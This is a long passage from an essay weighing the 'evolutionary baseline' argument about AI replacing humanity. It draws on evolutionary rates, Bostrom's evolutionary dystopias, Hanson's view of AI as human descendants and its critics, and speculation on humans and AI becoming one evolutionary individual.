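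The main reason this never happens is *stabilising selection*, which acts against extremes and keeps a trait near its present average. Very tall people need more food and put more strain on their hearts and joints, so at some point extra height stops being an advantage. Suppose the best height for a population suddenly shifts. In the model that De Lisle, Punzalan and colleagues (2020), in *Extinction and the temporal distribution of macroevolutionary bursts*, use, the average moves each generation by

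h²σ²(θ − z) / (σ² + ω²)

where z is the current average, θ the best value, σ² the variance of the trait, and ω² a measure of how forgiving selection is. With σ² = 1 and ω² = 3, as in their simulations, and a heritability of 0.4, the population closes a tenth of the remaining gap each generation. If the best height rises by one standard deviation, people cover half the distance in about 200 years and nine tenths in about 600. Then the change practically stops, even though the genes that affect height still vary as much as before.

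In the first generation, the average would move by 0.1 standard deviations, five times as fast as in the worked example. After 100,000 years, it would have moved by one standard deviation in total, so the average rate over that period would be more than 300 times slower than in the first generation. Both rates would be correct, but it would be a mistake to multiply the early one by a million years.

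In *The million-year wait for macroevolutionary bursts*, Uyeda, Hansen and colleagues (2011) combined more than 8,000 measurements of body size in mammals, birds, lizards and snakes, drawn from historical records, fossils and comparisons between living species, to test how change adds up over different periods. Body size often changed quickly over short periods, but for intervals of up to about a million years the changes stayed within bounds and did not accumulate. Over longer intervals, up to 360 million years, species diverged more and more. The best-fitting model combined constant small fluctuations with rare, large bursts. Uyeda and colleagues suggest that the fluctuations are responses to local conditions, while bursts happen when a species permanently takes up a new way of life.

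Coyne was not convinced by this explanation. In *Want evolutionary change wait a million years* (Why Evolution Is True, 2011), he also wrote that someone needs to test whether the pattern holds for traits other than body size. This matters for the baseline argument because a species could keep the same body size for a million years while its hands, diet or social life changed considerably. *Early bursts of body size and shape evolution are rare* extends the result a little by including body shape as well as size across many groups of animals. Long-term change in those groups also usually fell short of what short-term rates would predict.

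Comparing rates of evolution across different periods can mislead. A rate is an amount of change divided by time, so if the amount of change is unrelated to time, the rate falls as the period gets longer. De Lisle and Svensson (2025), in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*, show that rates fall over longer periods almost regardless of how evolution works. The pattern appears in simulated drift at a constant rate, and in data, mostly from fish, on changes within a single generation, which cannot be evolution. Of three kinds of directional evolution they simulated, only the breeder's equation with constant selection gave a rate that did not depend on the period. In the other two, the population either slowed down as it approached a new best value, or sped up until it kept pace with a steadily moving one.

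Falling rates are therefore weak evidence for stabilising selection, and the total amount of change is more informative. De Lisle and Svensson analysed this total using the body sizes from Uyeda and colleagues, and confirmed that it was largely unrelated to time except over very long periods. The point at which change starts to increase with time is less definite than "a million years" suggests. In one version of their analysis it came after about 72,000 years, and models with several such turning points fitted better still. The data combine many species, so they do not trace the path of any single one.

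Landis and Schraiber (2017), in *Pulsed evolution shaped modern vertebrate body sizes*, found a similar pattern in living species. They compared models in which body size drifts gradually, stays near a best value or changes in sudden jumps. Across 66 groups containing nearly 10,000 species, models with jumps fitted best in about a third of the groups. Schraiber (2018), *The sudden sprints of evolution*, estimates roughly one jump every 10 million years. On this scale, a jump that takes 10,000 years looks instantaneous.

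Extinction may also explain why large changes are rare. De Lisle and colleagues argue that the best value for a trait may often move a long way, but that the species affected usually die out. The surviving species, which biologists can study today, are those whose circumstances changed little. In the simplest version of their model, a population whose average is at the best value grows by half each generation, and it starts to shrink when its average is about 1.8 standard deviations away. If the best value suddenly moves by 6 standard deviations, a population of 12,000 in which the trait has a heritability of 0.4 falls to less than one individual in three generations, before its average has moved a third of the way to the new value.

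Humans can avoid extinction in ways other animals can't. They can wear coats, farm, vaccinate and build houses, and there are billions of them. But the same inventions reduce the pressure to change biologically. Heated homes, for example, weaken selection for fur. The work of De Lisle and colleagues means that the alternative to staying much the same may often be extinction without descendants, which is a much less reassuring precedent for the baseline argument than slow transformation.

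### The human lineage as a test

The body size of human ancestors partly fits the general pattern. According to *Long-term patterns of body mass and stature evolution within the hominin lineage*, human ancestors and their relatives grew larger overall during the past 4.4 million years, though several species that lived between 3.2 and 2.2 million years ago were smaller than earlier ones. Body mass in the genus *Homo* stayed similar throughout the Middle and Late Pleistocene, about 770,000 to 12,000 years ago, apart from exceptions such as the small-bodied *Homo naledi*.

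Brain size is the best case for step 1. It roughly tripled in three million years, from about 450 to 1,350 cubic centimetres. If the standard deviation among people today is around 120, the increase is about 7.5 standard deviations. Over 107,000 generations, that averages 0.00007 standard deviations per generation, nearly 300 times slower than in the worked example. So even one of the most dramatic changes in human history does not support projecting the breeder's equation over a million years. It does show that a slow average rate can make descendants very different from their ancestors, at least when the change continues in one direction and affects the brain.

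### How long mammal species last

Species lifespans give another way to judge the timescale. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* estimates that a typical mammal species lasts one to two million years, and other estimates for species in general run to about five million. The range is wide partly because fossils are scarce, so the oldest and youngest specimens of a species rarely show when it began and ended. It also depends on where palaeontologists draw the line between an ancestor and its descendant. *Homo erectus*, on the usual classification, lasted well over a million years, while the Neanderthals lasted a few hundred thousand.

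If a species had the same chance of going extinct in every century, the 300,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has already existed would not make its extinction any more likely. With an average lifespan of one million years, 37 per cent of species would last another million years, and with an average of five million, 82 per cent would. These figures are only a rough guide for humans, who are far more numerous and widespread than most mammals and are also able to destroy themselves.

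### What step 1 can claim

Step 1 is the claim that unguided evolution would change humanity beyond recognition. The table compares the projection from the breeder's equation with two rough calculations based on long-term evidence. The chance of a jump in body size is based on an average of one jump every 10 million years, and the survival figures assume a constant risk of a species ending.

| Time from now | Constant selection at the example rate | Chance of at least one jump in body size | Chance that a species lasts this long, for average lifespans of 1 and 5 million years |
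|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 7 standard deviations | 0.1% | 99% and 99.8% |
| 1 million years | 700 standard deviations | 10% | 37% and 82% |
| 10 million years | 7,000 standard deviations | 63% | Under 0.01% and 14% |

Over 10,000 years, step 1 is false for bodies if people remain one population. Ancient DNA from West Eurasia suggests shifts of around one standard deviation in some inherited traits, and a descendant who differed from us by that much would not stand out in a crowd today. Living conditions might change people's height, weight or health far more, but that would not be evolution. The evidence gives no reason to expect a larger genetic change in minds, although genetic scores built to predict schooling or schizophrenia are a poor measure of what people in the distant past thought and felt. Culture could make people's beliefs and habits unrecognisable in a few centuries,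 but an argument that relies on this is no longer about biology and has to be made separately.

Over a million years, step 1 is possible for bodies but shouldn't be assumed. Most evidence from other vertebrates suggests that body size would stay within bounds. De Lisle and colleagues use a standard deviation of 3 for the size of a jump, which for men's height means around 20 centimetres. That would be obvious, but it would hardly make people unrecognisable, though a taxonomist might give the descendants a new species name for a much smaller change. But a million years ago, the ancestors of modern humans had brains about a third smaller than people do now. Someone who predicted then that little would change would have been right about body size and badly wrong about much else. Isolated groups could also diverge further.

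Over ten million years, step 1 is likely to be true of bodies if humanity still has descendants, since the human and chimpanzee lineages separated more recently than that. But if most species die out within that time, the evolutionary baseline includes a large chance that humanity will have no descendants.

Conclusions about how minds change over these longer periods are much less secure than conclusions about bodies. Fossils preserve the size and rough shape of the brain but not desires, fears or humour, so forecasts about minds cannot be tested against a record like the one for body size. The growth of the brain suggests that minds can change a great deal in a million years, but not whether they will do so again, and a large brain may already have brought most of its advantages. Capacities such as attachment to children could persist for millions of years because they remain useful, even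 while the body changes, or they could change before the skeleton does. Any version of the baseline argument that requires human minds to become unrecognisable within a million years therefore relies on a guess.

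## Whether unguided evolution would preserve what people value

Step 2 of the baseline argument is that it would not be a catastrophe if unguided evolution changed humanity beyond recognition. This could mean that nobody would be to blame for the change, or that the change would destroy nothing of value. The argument depends on the second claim, but much of its appeal comes from the first.

Unguided evolution could do damage even though nobody steers it and nobody would be to blame, just as an earthquake can kill 100,000 people. Slow change can also do damage without wronging anyone. Some Mexican cave fish descend from river fish that could see. Their eyes degenerated over many generations in the dark, although each generation saw about as well as the one before. If people lost the ability to enjoy music or make friends in the same way, the ability would be gone even though no parents had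 noticed a difference between their children and themselves.

Human nature contains both good and bad, and evolution "does not guarantee goodness", according to *Limits to human enhancement*, a review of the debate about improving healthy people with technology. This is the usual reply to people who believe evolved change must be harmless, often because they trust nature in general. Whether evolution would preserve what people value therefore depends on what selection would favour in the future.

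### Two ways for progress to end badly

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) criticises what he calls the Panglossian view, after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that all is for the best. On this view, we can expect further change to be good because evolution has produced minds, language and reason from very simple beginnings, and culture and technology have since brought longer lives and greater wealth.

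His first objection is that past success may have been luck. Suppose that life began on a million planets and died out on 99.9 per cent of them before anyone evolved who could think about it. The inhabitants of the other thousand would all look back on an unbroken record of success, just as they would if life had succeeded everywhere, so they could not tell from the record whether success was likely. This objection applies only to steps that had to happen before anyone could think about evolution. It does not explain away the rise in life expectancy over the past two centuries, since people could have thought about evolution without it.

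The second objection is that a trend can end even if it was inevitable until now. Bostrom asks whether evolution could keep producing ever more complex and intelligent things and still eliminate everything people care about, and he describes two ways it could. He leaves aside sudden disasters and the possibility that life becomes simpler.

In the first scenario, the Mindless Outsourcers, engineers learn to *upload* minds, which means scanning a brain in fine detail and running a working model of it on a computer. Some uploaded people make many copies of themselves. Later it becomes possible to split minds into modules and connect modules from different minds. An upload with accounts to do can rent a better arithmetic module than its own, then a module that puts its thoughts into words, and finally one that makes its personal decisions. Uploads that prefer to do everything themselves are less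 efficient, so over time they lose out to those that outsource.

The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom compares its inhabitants to companies and states, which are complex and can act effectively but which most people value only for what they do for conscious beings. He admits that the scenario might fail if modules work well together only when they are made for one another, because something like a whole human mind would then remain the most efficient unit. He sees no strong reason to count on this, since the human mind may be the best design only for a brain made of neurons. He also says that the scenario is a disaster because the machines are not conscious, not because they have replaced biological humans.

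In the second scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the future population may well be conscious. But people enjoy humour, love, games, art and friendship because the dispositions behind them helped their ancestors survive and have children. Future conditions may reward only repetitive work. Workers who never wanted to do anything else would then outcompete the rest, and most of what makes life worth living would disappear.

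In both scenarios, the playful or conscious types might survive without falling in number while their share of the world's wealth shrank towards zero. Bostrom still counts this as a disaster, because their competitors would take up space, energy and matter that these types could have put to better use. He also argues that being fitter would not make the winners deserve their victory. If a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter, but nobody would think the outcome was good.

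### What would evolve if technology stood still

Bostrom thinks people underestimate these dangers because they live in unusual times. People who wanted as many children as possible would donate sperm or eggs whenever they could. Most people don't, and many couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. Humans evolved to want sex and to love the children they have, and before reliable contraception that was enough to produce large families. Bostrom calls this an *evolutionary disequilibrium*, since the dispositions people inherited no longer maximise their offspring.

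If technology and society somehow stayed as they are, selection would gradually remove the mismatch between what people want and what would give them the most descendants. People might evolve a direct desire for as many descendants as possible, or a strong instinctive dislike of birth control. Cultural change could have the same effect faster. Bostrom's example is the Hutterites, a religious community in North America that opposed birth control and whose women had nine children on average.

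Suppose that 1 per cent of people belong to a group whose women have three surviving children each, that everyone else has two, and that all children grow up to have as many children as their parents did. The group would make up half of the population after about 11 generations, or a little over 300 years. But if a third of its children left in each generation, the group would stay the same size. People cannot leave their genes behind as they can leave a group, but the selection geneticists have measured in living populations is much weaker than in this example.

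A population with a strong desire for children could not grow for long. If every woman had nine surviving children, ten generations would turn today's 8 billion people into about 180 for every square metre of land. Long before that, food and space would run short and average income would fall to what people need to survive, as the economist Thomas Malthus feared in 1798. According to Bostrom, income has risen since then only because the economy has grown faster than the population. This has been possible because people want fewer children than they could have and because human reproduction is slow.

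Life in that future would be hard, but it would still contain things people value. Wanting more children is no loss in itself, and Bostrom includes parenting among the activities that give life meaning. People also lived near subsistence for most of history and still danced, joked and told stories. Frozen technology would therefore threaten people's prosperity much more than the things they value most.

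The two dystopias are worse, but both assume uploading. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, so their population might double within days, and a slight advantage could transform it within months. Biological humans take more than a decade to mature, and their babies die without care, so selection continues to favor parents who are attached to their children, and probably adults who cooperate. Biological brains also can't swap modules. A defender of the baseline argument can fairly reply that both dystopias fall outside the evolutionary baseline, which is purely biological.

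Selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, which may not be what makes life good.

H. G. Wells described a biological version in his 1895 novel *The Time Machine*. A traveller to the year 802,701 finds that humanity has survived, but its descendants have split into two species. The Eloi are small, pretty and gentle, but they have almost no curiosity, and when one of them is drowning the others do nothing. The Morlocks live underground, look after the machines and eat the Eloi. The traveller guesses that the Eloi descend from a leisured class whose comfort made intelligence useless, and the Morlocks from the workers who served them.

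Wells's story is no evidence that this will happen, but real brains can shrink too. The small people who lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago had brains of about 400 cubic centimetres. On one hypothesis, they descended from *Homo erectus*, whose brain was about twice that size. Greaves's standard for successors, intelligence and sentience, allows for such cases. The Eloi are sentient but barely intelligent, so even someone who cares nothing for the human form can see them as a sad end to human history.

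### Whether useless pleasures would survive

One reason for hope is that selection often preserves traits that look useless. A peacock's tail is heavy and conspicuous, and only a healthy bird can bear the burden, so peahens that prefer large tails choose healthy mates. Music, jokes and dancing may have evolved partly as similar, hard-to-fake signals of intelligence, energy or wealth. If future beings also needed such signals, play and art might survive because of the effort and resources they require.

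Bostrom thinks this is possible but gives three reasons for doubt. Many displays serve to attract mates, and advanced beings may not reproduce sexually. They may also have more efficient ways to prove their qualities, just as a bank today looks at statements and certificates and ignores an applicant's expensive watch. Finally, many extravagant displays have no value in themselves, such as the public destruction of wealth by competing Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, or the macho posturing that leads to gang violence.

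The doubt about mates applies mainly to uploads. As long as humans reproduce sexually, they have to choose partners, so costly display is more likely to preserve what people value on the evolutionary baseline than in the world Bostrom had in mind. Auditing would also replace display less easily in courtship than in banking, since people want to enjoy a partner's company as well as verify their qualities. But the third doubt applies in either case. A population in which young men compete by fighting could be as stable as one in which they compete by singing, and selection has no general tendency to favor singing.

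### A single authority over selection

If the default course is bad, one option Bostrom considers is to stop dangerous variants from arising. Advanced genetic technology could screen embryos for unwanted mutations, and uploads could check every copy against the original. But new kinds of character also arise through learning, enhancement and contact with new ideas. Some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population. Preventing every dangerous variant might require forbidding all change, which he thinks would be bad in itself.

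He prefers to change the conditions that decide who reproduces and prospers. Laws and institutions already affect this, and governments could go further, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that remain conscious and playful. Harmless competitors could stay, and even property-owning robots without feelings might do good by creating more wealth than they took.

A free market would probably not preserve the playful types by itself. The more productive types might steal from them or persuade governments to favour the productive, and they would be first to reach unclaimed resources in space. The playful types might have children who did not share their preferences. Millions of people might want playful types to exist in the far future, but each might leave it to others to pay.

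Bostrom argues that only a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution in this way. A country that held back its most efficient members would fall behind countries that did not, so selection would continue between countries. A singleton would have no outside rivals. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance, a very powerful machine or even a moral code that everybody upheld, and it might interfere little with daily life.

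A singleton could be worse than the problem it is meant to solve. Bostrom himself warns that it would raise the risk of a permanent, global oppressive regime. *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi's paper on how competition shapes the long run, cites the economist Bryan Caplan's reasons for thinking that such a regime would last. Its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with, and its rulers could let the economy and science stagnate without falling behind anyone. The paper also mentions Robin Hanson's worry that a world government would slowly decay without competition, as organisms, legal systems and firms seem to.

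Even a good singleton might not last long enough. Assadi points out that one that ruled for a million years and then broke up would have governed for only a tiny part of the time that the Earth remains habitable. He also doubts that people can do much to bring about the right outcome. If competitive pressure matters more than deliberate choice, as the worry assumes, then a deliberate campaign against that pressure is less likely to succeed.

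Biological evolution alone hardly seems to justify taking such risks. Uploads might outgrow every institution within months, but a harmful trend in human genes would take centuries or longer. Governments could respond with ordinary policies, such as better childcare, which might weaken the selection measured in Britain.

### Steered evolution as a rival baseline

Ordinary policy changes selection indirectly, while editing genes is a more direct method. In *Breaking Evolution's Chains*, Powell and Buchanan (2011) compare deliberate genetic change with the unintentional change that evolution brings. They argue that the constraints on unintentional change severely limit its ability to benefit people and help them survive, and they call it "wantonly destructive of life".

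In a companion article, *Breaking evolution's chains* (2011), Powell and Buchanan criticise the idea that natural selection is a master engineer whose designs people should leave alone. According to Locke's *The Promise of CRISPR for Human Germline Editing* (2020), they list a dozen deficiencies of evolution, including many examples of poor design and the fact that it favours survival rather than the best possible result.

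In 1957 the biologist George Williams proposed that a gene variant that helps people when they are young can spread even if it badly harms them when they are old, because by then most people have had their children or died of something else. Unguided evolution therefore has little tendency to remove the illnesses of old age. People could target those illnesses directly by editing genes.

How selection removes a harmful variant also matters morally, because the variant becomes rarer only when some carriers die early or have fewer children than other people. A variant with a 1 per cent disadvantage takes hundreds of generations to go from common to rare. If parents could safely replace it in embryos, it might disappear within a few generations without anyone having to die. The companion article accordingly describes genetic engineering as more efficient and more "morally palatable" than evolution.

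Powell and Buchanan admit that trust in nature contains a "kernel of truth" and that genetic engineers need rules of caution. Bostrom and Sandberg, in *The Wisdom of Nature*, explain that people understand complex evolved systems poorly, so their attempts to improve them often fail or make things worse. According to an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bostrom and Sandberg suggest asking why, if a proposed change really is an improvement, humans have not already evolved to have it. Without a good answer, the presumption is against the change.

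Some changes pass this test easily. Reliable control over their own fertility would have left humans with fewer descendants, so they did not evolve it, yet many people are glad to have contraception. The companion article objects that tests based on a trait's evolutionary history assume too much about how well selection works and give only indirect evidence of what will happen if someone alters a gene. It recommends studying cause and effect in an organism's development instead.

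Another risk is that popular edits might make people too alike. Potato blight devastated Ireland in the 1840s partly because farmers had planted clones of a single variety over wide areas, and some critics fear that genetic engineering would leave humans equally exposed to disease. Powell (2010), in *The Evolutionary Biological Implications of Human Genetic Engineering*, replies that it would have a negligible effect on human genetic diversity. The rate of new mutations supports his claim. At 70 per child, a generation of 8 billion people produces about 560 billion, or nearly 190 for each position in the genome. A few thousand popular edits would hardly affect this supply. The danger would be more serious if nearly everybody chose the same version of a gene that affects immunity.

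If people can steer evolution, unguided evolution is the wrong baseline for judging AI, or at least only one of several. As before, A is the value of a future in which AI changes or replaces humanity, and E is the value of a future of unguided evolution. If S is the value of a future of steered evolution and q is the chance that people manage to steer it, the expected value of the future without advanced AI is qS + (1 − q)E. When E and A are both 20, S is 100 and q is a quarter, this expected value is 40. The loss from AI is then 20, whereas it would be zero if AI were compared with unguided evolution alone.

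These numbers are made up, and S could also be lower than E. Parents might edit their children badly, or a government might impose its own ideal. Muller, for example, wanted society to control who had children. Free choice could also lead to a result that no family chose. If every couple tried to make their son a little taller than his classmates, all the boys would end up taller, with bigger hearts to maintain and no advantage over one another.

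### Whether humanity would choose its future

Assadi studies this problem on a much larger scale. He defines an *evolutionary future* as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. This definition is wider than the evolutionary baseline because it covers changes in institutions, technology and culture as well as genes. It also leaves open whether such a future would be good or bad.

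His main example is agriculture. Farming fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. Early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease, so most people would probably have rejected the change if asked. Competition can also change what people want. This is one cause of *value drift*, which is change in what a population cares about that does not come from reasoning its members would endorse. Even if people later gained control, they would be choosing with values that competition had already changed.

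Assadi names three conditions that could prevent this:

- A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but that hardly anyone wants.
- States or other groups could achieve the same through strong voluntary coordination. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey prevented overfishing by drawing lots for numbered spots and moving along by one each day, and they enforced this system themselves. Countries have also worked together to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.
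- Defence could become so much easier than attack that a group could ignore its competitors. The hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands kept their way of life while no farmers could reach them by sea.

A world government, successful coordination or a strong advantage for defence would each make choice possible, but would not guarantee a good one. Assadi argues that it is hard to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future if all three conditions failed. If so, the probability of such a future is at least the probability that all three fail. If each has a 50 per cent chance of failing, given that the ones before it have failed, that probability is 12.5 per cent. For it to be below 1 per cent, with each condition equally likely to hold, each would need a nearly 80 per cent chance of holding.

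This lower bound depends on the assumption that competition would lead to a future almost nobody would choose. If competition sometimes led to a future people would have been happy to choose, the probability could be smaller. Assadi acknowledges that competition has helped to produce many good things today, but he thinks it would be strange if what is advantageous and what is good always coincided.

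He also warns that people may not keep the amount of choice they have now. Incomes are far above subsistence, and technology changes so fast that the most competitive practices at one stage don't have time to spread everywhere before the next, but both conditions could be temporary. But future technology might make choice easier, for instance if reliable lie detectors helped leaders trust one another, or if AI systems with stable goals enforced an agreement for a very long time.

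On this account, it is uncertain whether people can steer their evolution, and both those who assume they can and those who rule it out are too confident. Ruling it out is the mistake that matters for the baseline argument, because unguided evolution is the right comparison for AI only if people cannot steer it.

### A bad baseline does not make the alternative good

Step 2 is more plausible over shorter periods than over longer ones. Over 10,000 years, unguided evolution would probably preserve most of what people value, but only because it would change people so little that step 1 fails. Over a million years or more, when step 1 might hold, there is much less reason to be confident that the change would be harmless. Parental love and music might well survive, but no general mechanism would protect either of them if it stopped helping people to leave descendants.

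A defender can give up step 2 and fall back on the weak reading, that AI is no worse than evolution would have been. This is consistent, but it does not justify AI-driven change. A drug that kills nine patients out of ten is no worse than a disease that does the same, but a doctor who knew this would still look for another treatment.

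## The claim that AI systems are descendants like any others

A defender of the baseline argument does not have to rely on genes, because people also pass on culture. Robin Hanson argues that culture would change people's values much sooner than evolution could change their bodies, so future humans would be strangers to us even if nobody built advanced AI. He also argues that AI systems are our descendants just as those future humans would be, and that people have no special reason to fear them.

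### A baseline of cultural change

Hanson makes the case about culture in a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. It rests on three assumptions:

- Humans are culturally very flexible, as anthropologists have documented in great detail.
- Over the past 100,000 years cultures have changed greatly, at a pace that roughly tracked technology and the economy.
- Technological and economic change will probably become more than 50 times faster within the next century or so.

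If all three are right, people's descendants will soon have very different values, beliefs and habits. Hanson calls these descendants "unaligned", the word AI researchers use for systems whose goals differ from what people want. If change ran 50 times faster than it does today, a parent and a child born 30 years later would be as far apart as people born 1,500 years apart at the present pace. The old and the young would be alive at the same time and might come into conflict, and the young would have more power. Hanson hopes that older people could retire to the margins and live off their investments, but he does not think this is assured.

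Hanson thinks reasoning had little to do with most past changes in values. In a recorded conversation that the game designer Frank Lantz summarises in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, he explains values as adaptations to circumstances. Farming societies needed obedience and hierarchy, for example, and as people grew richer they partly returned to the looser ways of foragers. On this account, most historical change in values has been value drift.

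Moving from genes to culture makes step 1 of the baseline argument, that humanity would change beyond recognition, much easier to defend. The genetic version depended on a guess about how minds might change over a million years. Hanson's version needs only a century or two, and written records show that people's values have changed before. But the move to culture makes step 2, that the change would be no catastrophe, harder to defend. Slow genetic change seemed harmless partly because nobody would live through it. Many people would live through Hanson's future, and they could say they hated it. Parents, churches, schools and governments also influence culture constantly, so a cultural baseline is less fixed than a genetic one.

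The third assumption may also bring AI back into a baseline that is supposed to exclude it. According to Lantz, Hanson estimates that the world economy took about 250,000 years to double 20,000 years ago, took 1,000 years a few centuries ago, and takes 15 years today. Another jump, of 50 times, would cut that to less than four months. Biological humans take about two decades to grow up and learn a trade, so it is hard to see what could cause such a jump except AI or something very like it. Without the jump, human values would still change, but probably over many generations.

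### Whether culture has overtaken genes

Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood of the University of Maine offer some support for Hanson's emphasis on culture. In a preprint, Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, compare the two kinds of inheritance by dividing the breeder's equation by the length of a generation, G:

ΔZ = h²S / G

Here ΔZ is the change in a trait per unit of time, h² its heritability, S the selection differential and G the generation time. For genes, G is 25 to 30 years. For culture, it is the time between learning something and passing it on, which can be seconds. Learners can also raise S by choosing the best people to copy, and teachers can raise h² by correcting mistakes. Suppose that h²S is 0.02 standard deviations in both cases and that people pass on a cultural trait once a year. The cultural trait would change by 2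 standard deviations in a century, and the genetic one by about 0.07.

Waring and Wood divide the shift from genes to culture into three stages. First, genes evolve that make people better at learning from one another. Then genes and culture change together, as when dairy farming spread along with the ability to digest milk in adulthood. Finally, cultural solutions to problems spread before genes can change. Caesarean sections, for example, save mothers and babies who would once have died, which weakens selection for easier births. Waring and Wood estimate that humanity has recently entered this last stage. If the shift were ever complete, the group would be the main unit of evolution. Discover Magazine quotes their speculation that genes would then become "secondary structures" that culture ultimately governs.

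This supports the claim that culture can change people faster than genes can, but gives much less support to the claim that people's deepest values will soon be unrecognisable. Most of the examples are tools, treatments and institutions, and a society can adopt caesarean sections because its members love their children as much as their ancestors did. Waring and Wood also call the transition "far from complete" and write that genes still play an overwhelmingly large role in shaping human traits. Their theory predicts how the balance will shift, but according to the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*, long-term data collection to test it has not begun.

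The theory also does not imply that cultural change is good. The university's statement cautions against treating cultural evolution as progress or as inevitable, and in it Wood says that evolution can produce "both good solutions and brutal outcomes". Assadi makes a similar point using the spread of farming, one of the preprint's examples.

### What Hanson means by "descendant"

If culture is a form of inheritance, then beings who inherit human culture might count as heirs. Hanson calls such beings descendants in Overcoming Bias' *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, where he says he uses the word literally, as a technical term from the general theory of selection. Selection favours anything that tends to cause similar things to exist later, if those things have the same tendency. Those similar things are its descendants, whether or not they contain DNA. A thing can have descendants by lasting,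 by making other things more like itself, or by creating new things like itself. Someone who persuades a neighbour to adopt her habits therefore gains a cultural descendant.

Hanson accepts the odd consequences of this definition. If someone kicks a pebble and it knocks other pebbles in the same direction, those pebbles are technically the person's descendants. They are poor descendants because they share few features with the person and friction soon ends the line, as infertility does for a mule. A computer virus is a better descendant, especially if it can change its copies. A novel is a descendant of its author, and so are the novels and novelists it influences.

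AI systems qualify as descendants much more easily under the definition of "genes" that Hanson uses in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, which covers whatever parts of people code for their behaviour and that of their descendants. He says that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least the past 10,000 years. Developers want AI systems to fit into human society, so they give them tendencies to express and value friendship, art, law, democracy and much else. AI systems that help build better ones will tend to pass these features on.

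Hanson claims that evolved creatures are wary of rivals who live alongside them, even similar ones, but indulgent towards their descendants, even very different ones. He counts future AI systems as descendants because they do not exist yet, and he calls fighting one's descendants because they are strange "a huge evolutionary mistake". He compares it to forbidding anyone to leave Earth because people in space might one day outnumber those who stayed. Until someone leaves, the future people in space are not a rival group, since anyone now on Earth could be their ancestor.

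Hanson thinks some descendants deserve more indulgence than others. The best candidates inherit many of our features, need our support, do little harm to our other descendants and are likely to spread widely in many possible futures. He thinks advanced AI systems will probably do well by these standards, but people who fear AI dispute that such systems will do little harm.

### Whether the label gives anyone a reason

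One reader of Hanson's post objected that biologists use "descendant" for offspring and the offspring of offspring, and that few would accept his broader use. Theorists of culture also disagree about how literally to take the comparison with natural selection. Houkes (2012), in *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, discusses the philosopher Tim Lewens's view that these theorists study how cultural traits spread through populations without claiming that the traits evolve by natural selection. Houkes argues that this view does not describe the whole field, since some supporters of dual-inheritance theory do seem to have natural selection in mind.

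Hanson could give up the word "descendant" without losing much. A couple can love an adopted child as deeply as a biological one, so the kind of concern he has in mind doesn't require shared DNA. It is harder to explain why being a descendant in his sense should matter to anybody.

Part of Hanson's answer is that selection favours creatures that favour their descendants. This explains which instincts tend to spread, but it is not a reason for anyone to care about a particular thing. A couple who use contraception because they want only two children are not mistaken about what they want. Hanson's "evolutionary mistake" is a mistake only for someone who aims to leave as many descendants as possible, in his broad sense of "descendants".

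People's reasons for caring about their children also do not automatically apply to everything called a descendant. Another reader of the post remarked that people rarely care about descendants simply because they are descendants. They care about particular people they know and about humanity's shared capacities, such as the capacity for human-like experience. The pebbles illustrate this, since nobody owes them anything. Hanson himself ranks descendants partly by how many of our features they inherit, but then the features are the reason to care and descent adds little. Greaves judges successors directly by their features, intelligence and sentience, and that standard would apply equally to beings from another planet.

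Cancer is an even clearer example. Tasmanian devils suffer from a facial tumour whose cells pass from one animal to another and grow in the new host. The tumour began in a single devil and has evolved as a separate line since. The biologist Paul Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, cites it as proof that a new lineage can arise inside an organism and remain hostile to the kind of animal that produced it. The tumour is a descendant of a devil in Hanson's sense and also shares the devil's DNA, but neither fact gives living devils a reason to tolerate it.

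The tumour is also a rival, which is a problem for Hanson's division between rivals and descendants. AI systems would compete with people who are already alive, for work, land and political power. They count as future beings only until somebody builds them, and people deciding whether to build them can foresee the rivalry. In his analogy with space, Hanson grants that hostility to space settlement might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to be less suited to space than other people's. If AI systems are better suited than any human child to what he calls "mind-space", then by the same reasoning hostility to AI might make sense for everyone who cares especially about having human grandchildren.

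Rainey also questions whether present AI systems form a line of descent. Developers retrain and update them, and the improvements carry over to the next version, but the systems do not reproduce independently. He calls this "persistence without descent". Hanson's definition counts persistence, so the two disagree more about the meaning of "descendant" than about the facts. The difference matters for anyone using what biologists know about lineages to predict how AI systems will behave.

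### Humans and AI as a single individual

Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg argue in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) that AI might become part of what humans are, because growing dependence could bind the two into a single unit on which selection acts. Their main precedent is the complex cell. Two kinds of microbe began to live together more than a billion years ago, and over time neither could live without the other. One became the cell's nucleus, and the other became the mitochondria that supply its energy.

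The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) calls the idea speculative and lists some early signs of it. AI systems already influence whom people date, which jobs they get and what education they receive. People who rely on AI for memory and decisions may also find it hard to manage without it. Rainey and Hochberg imagine a future in which humans provide reproduction and energy while AI stores and coordinates information.

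Human dependence on AI would not be enough to make the two a new individual. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, specifies that children must inherit the interactions with AI that affect survival and reproduction. This could happen if each child received an AI system with algorithms copied from those of its parents. Families with different systems might then have different numbers of surviving children, and selection would act on the pair of human and machine. This does not happen systematically today, although parents pass on devices, accounts and settings.

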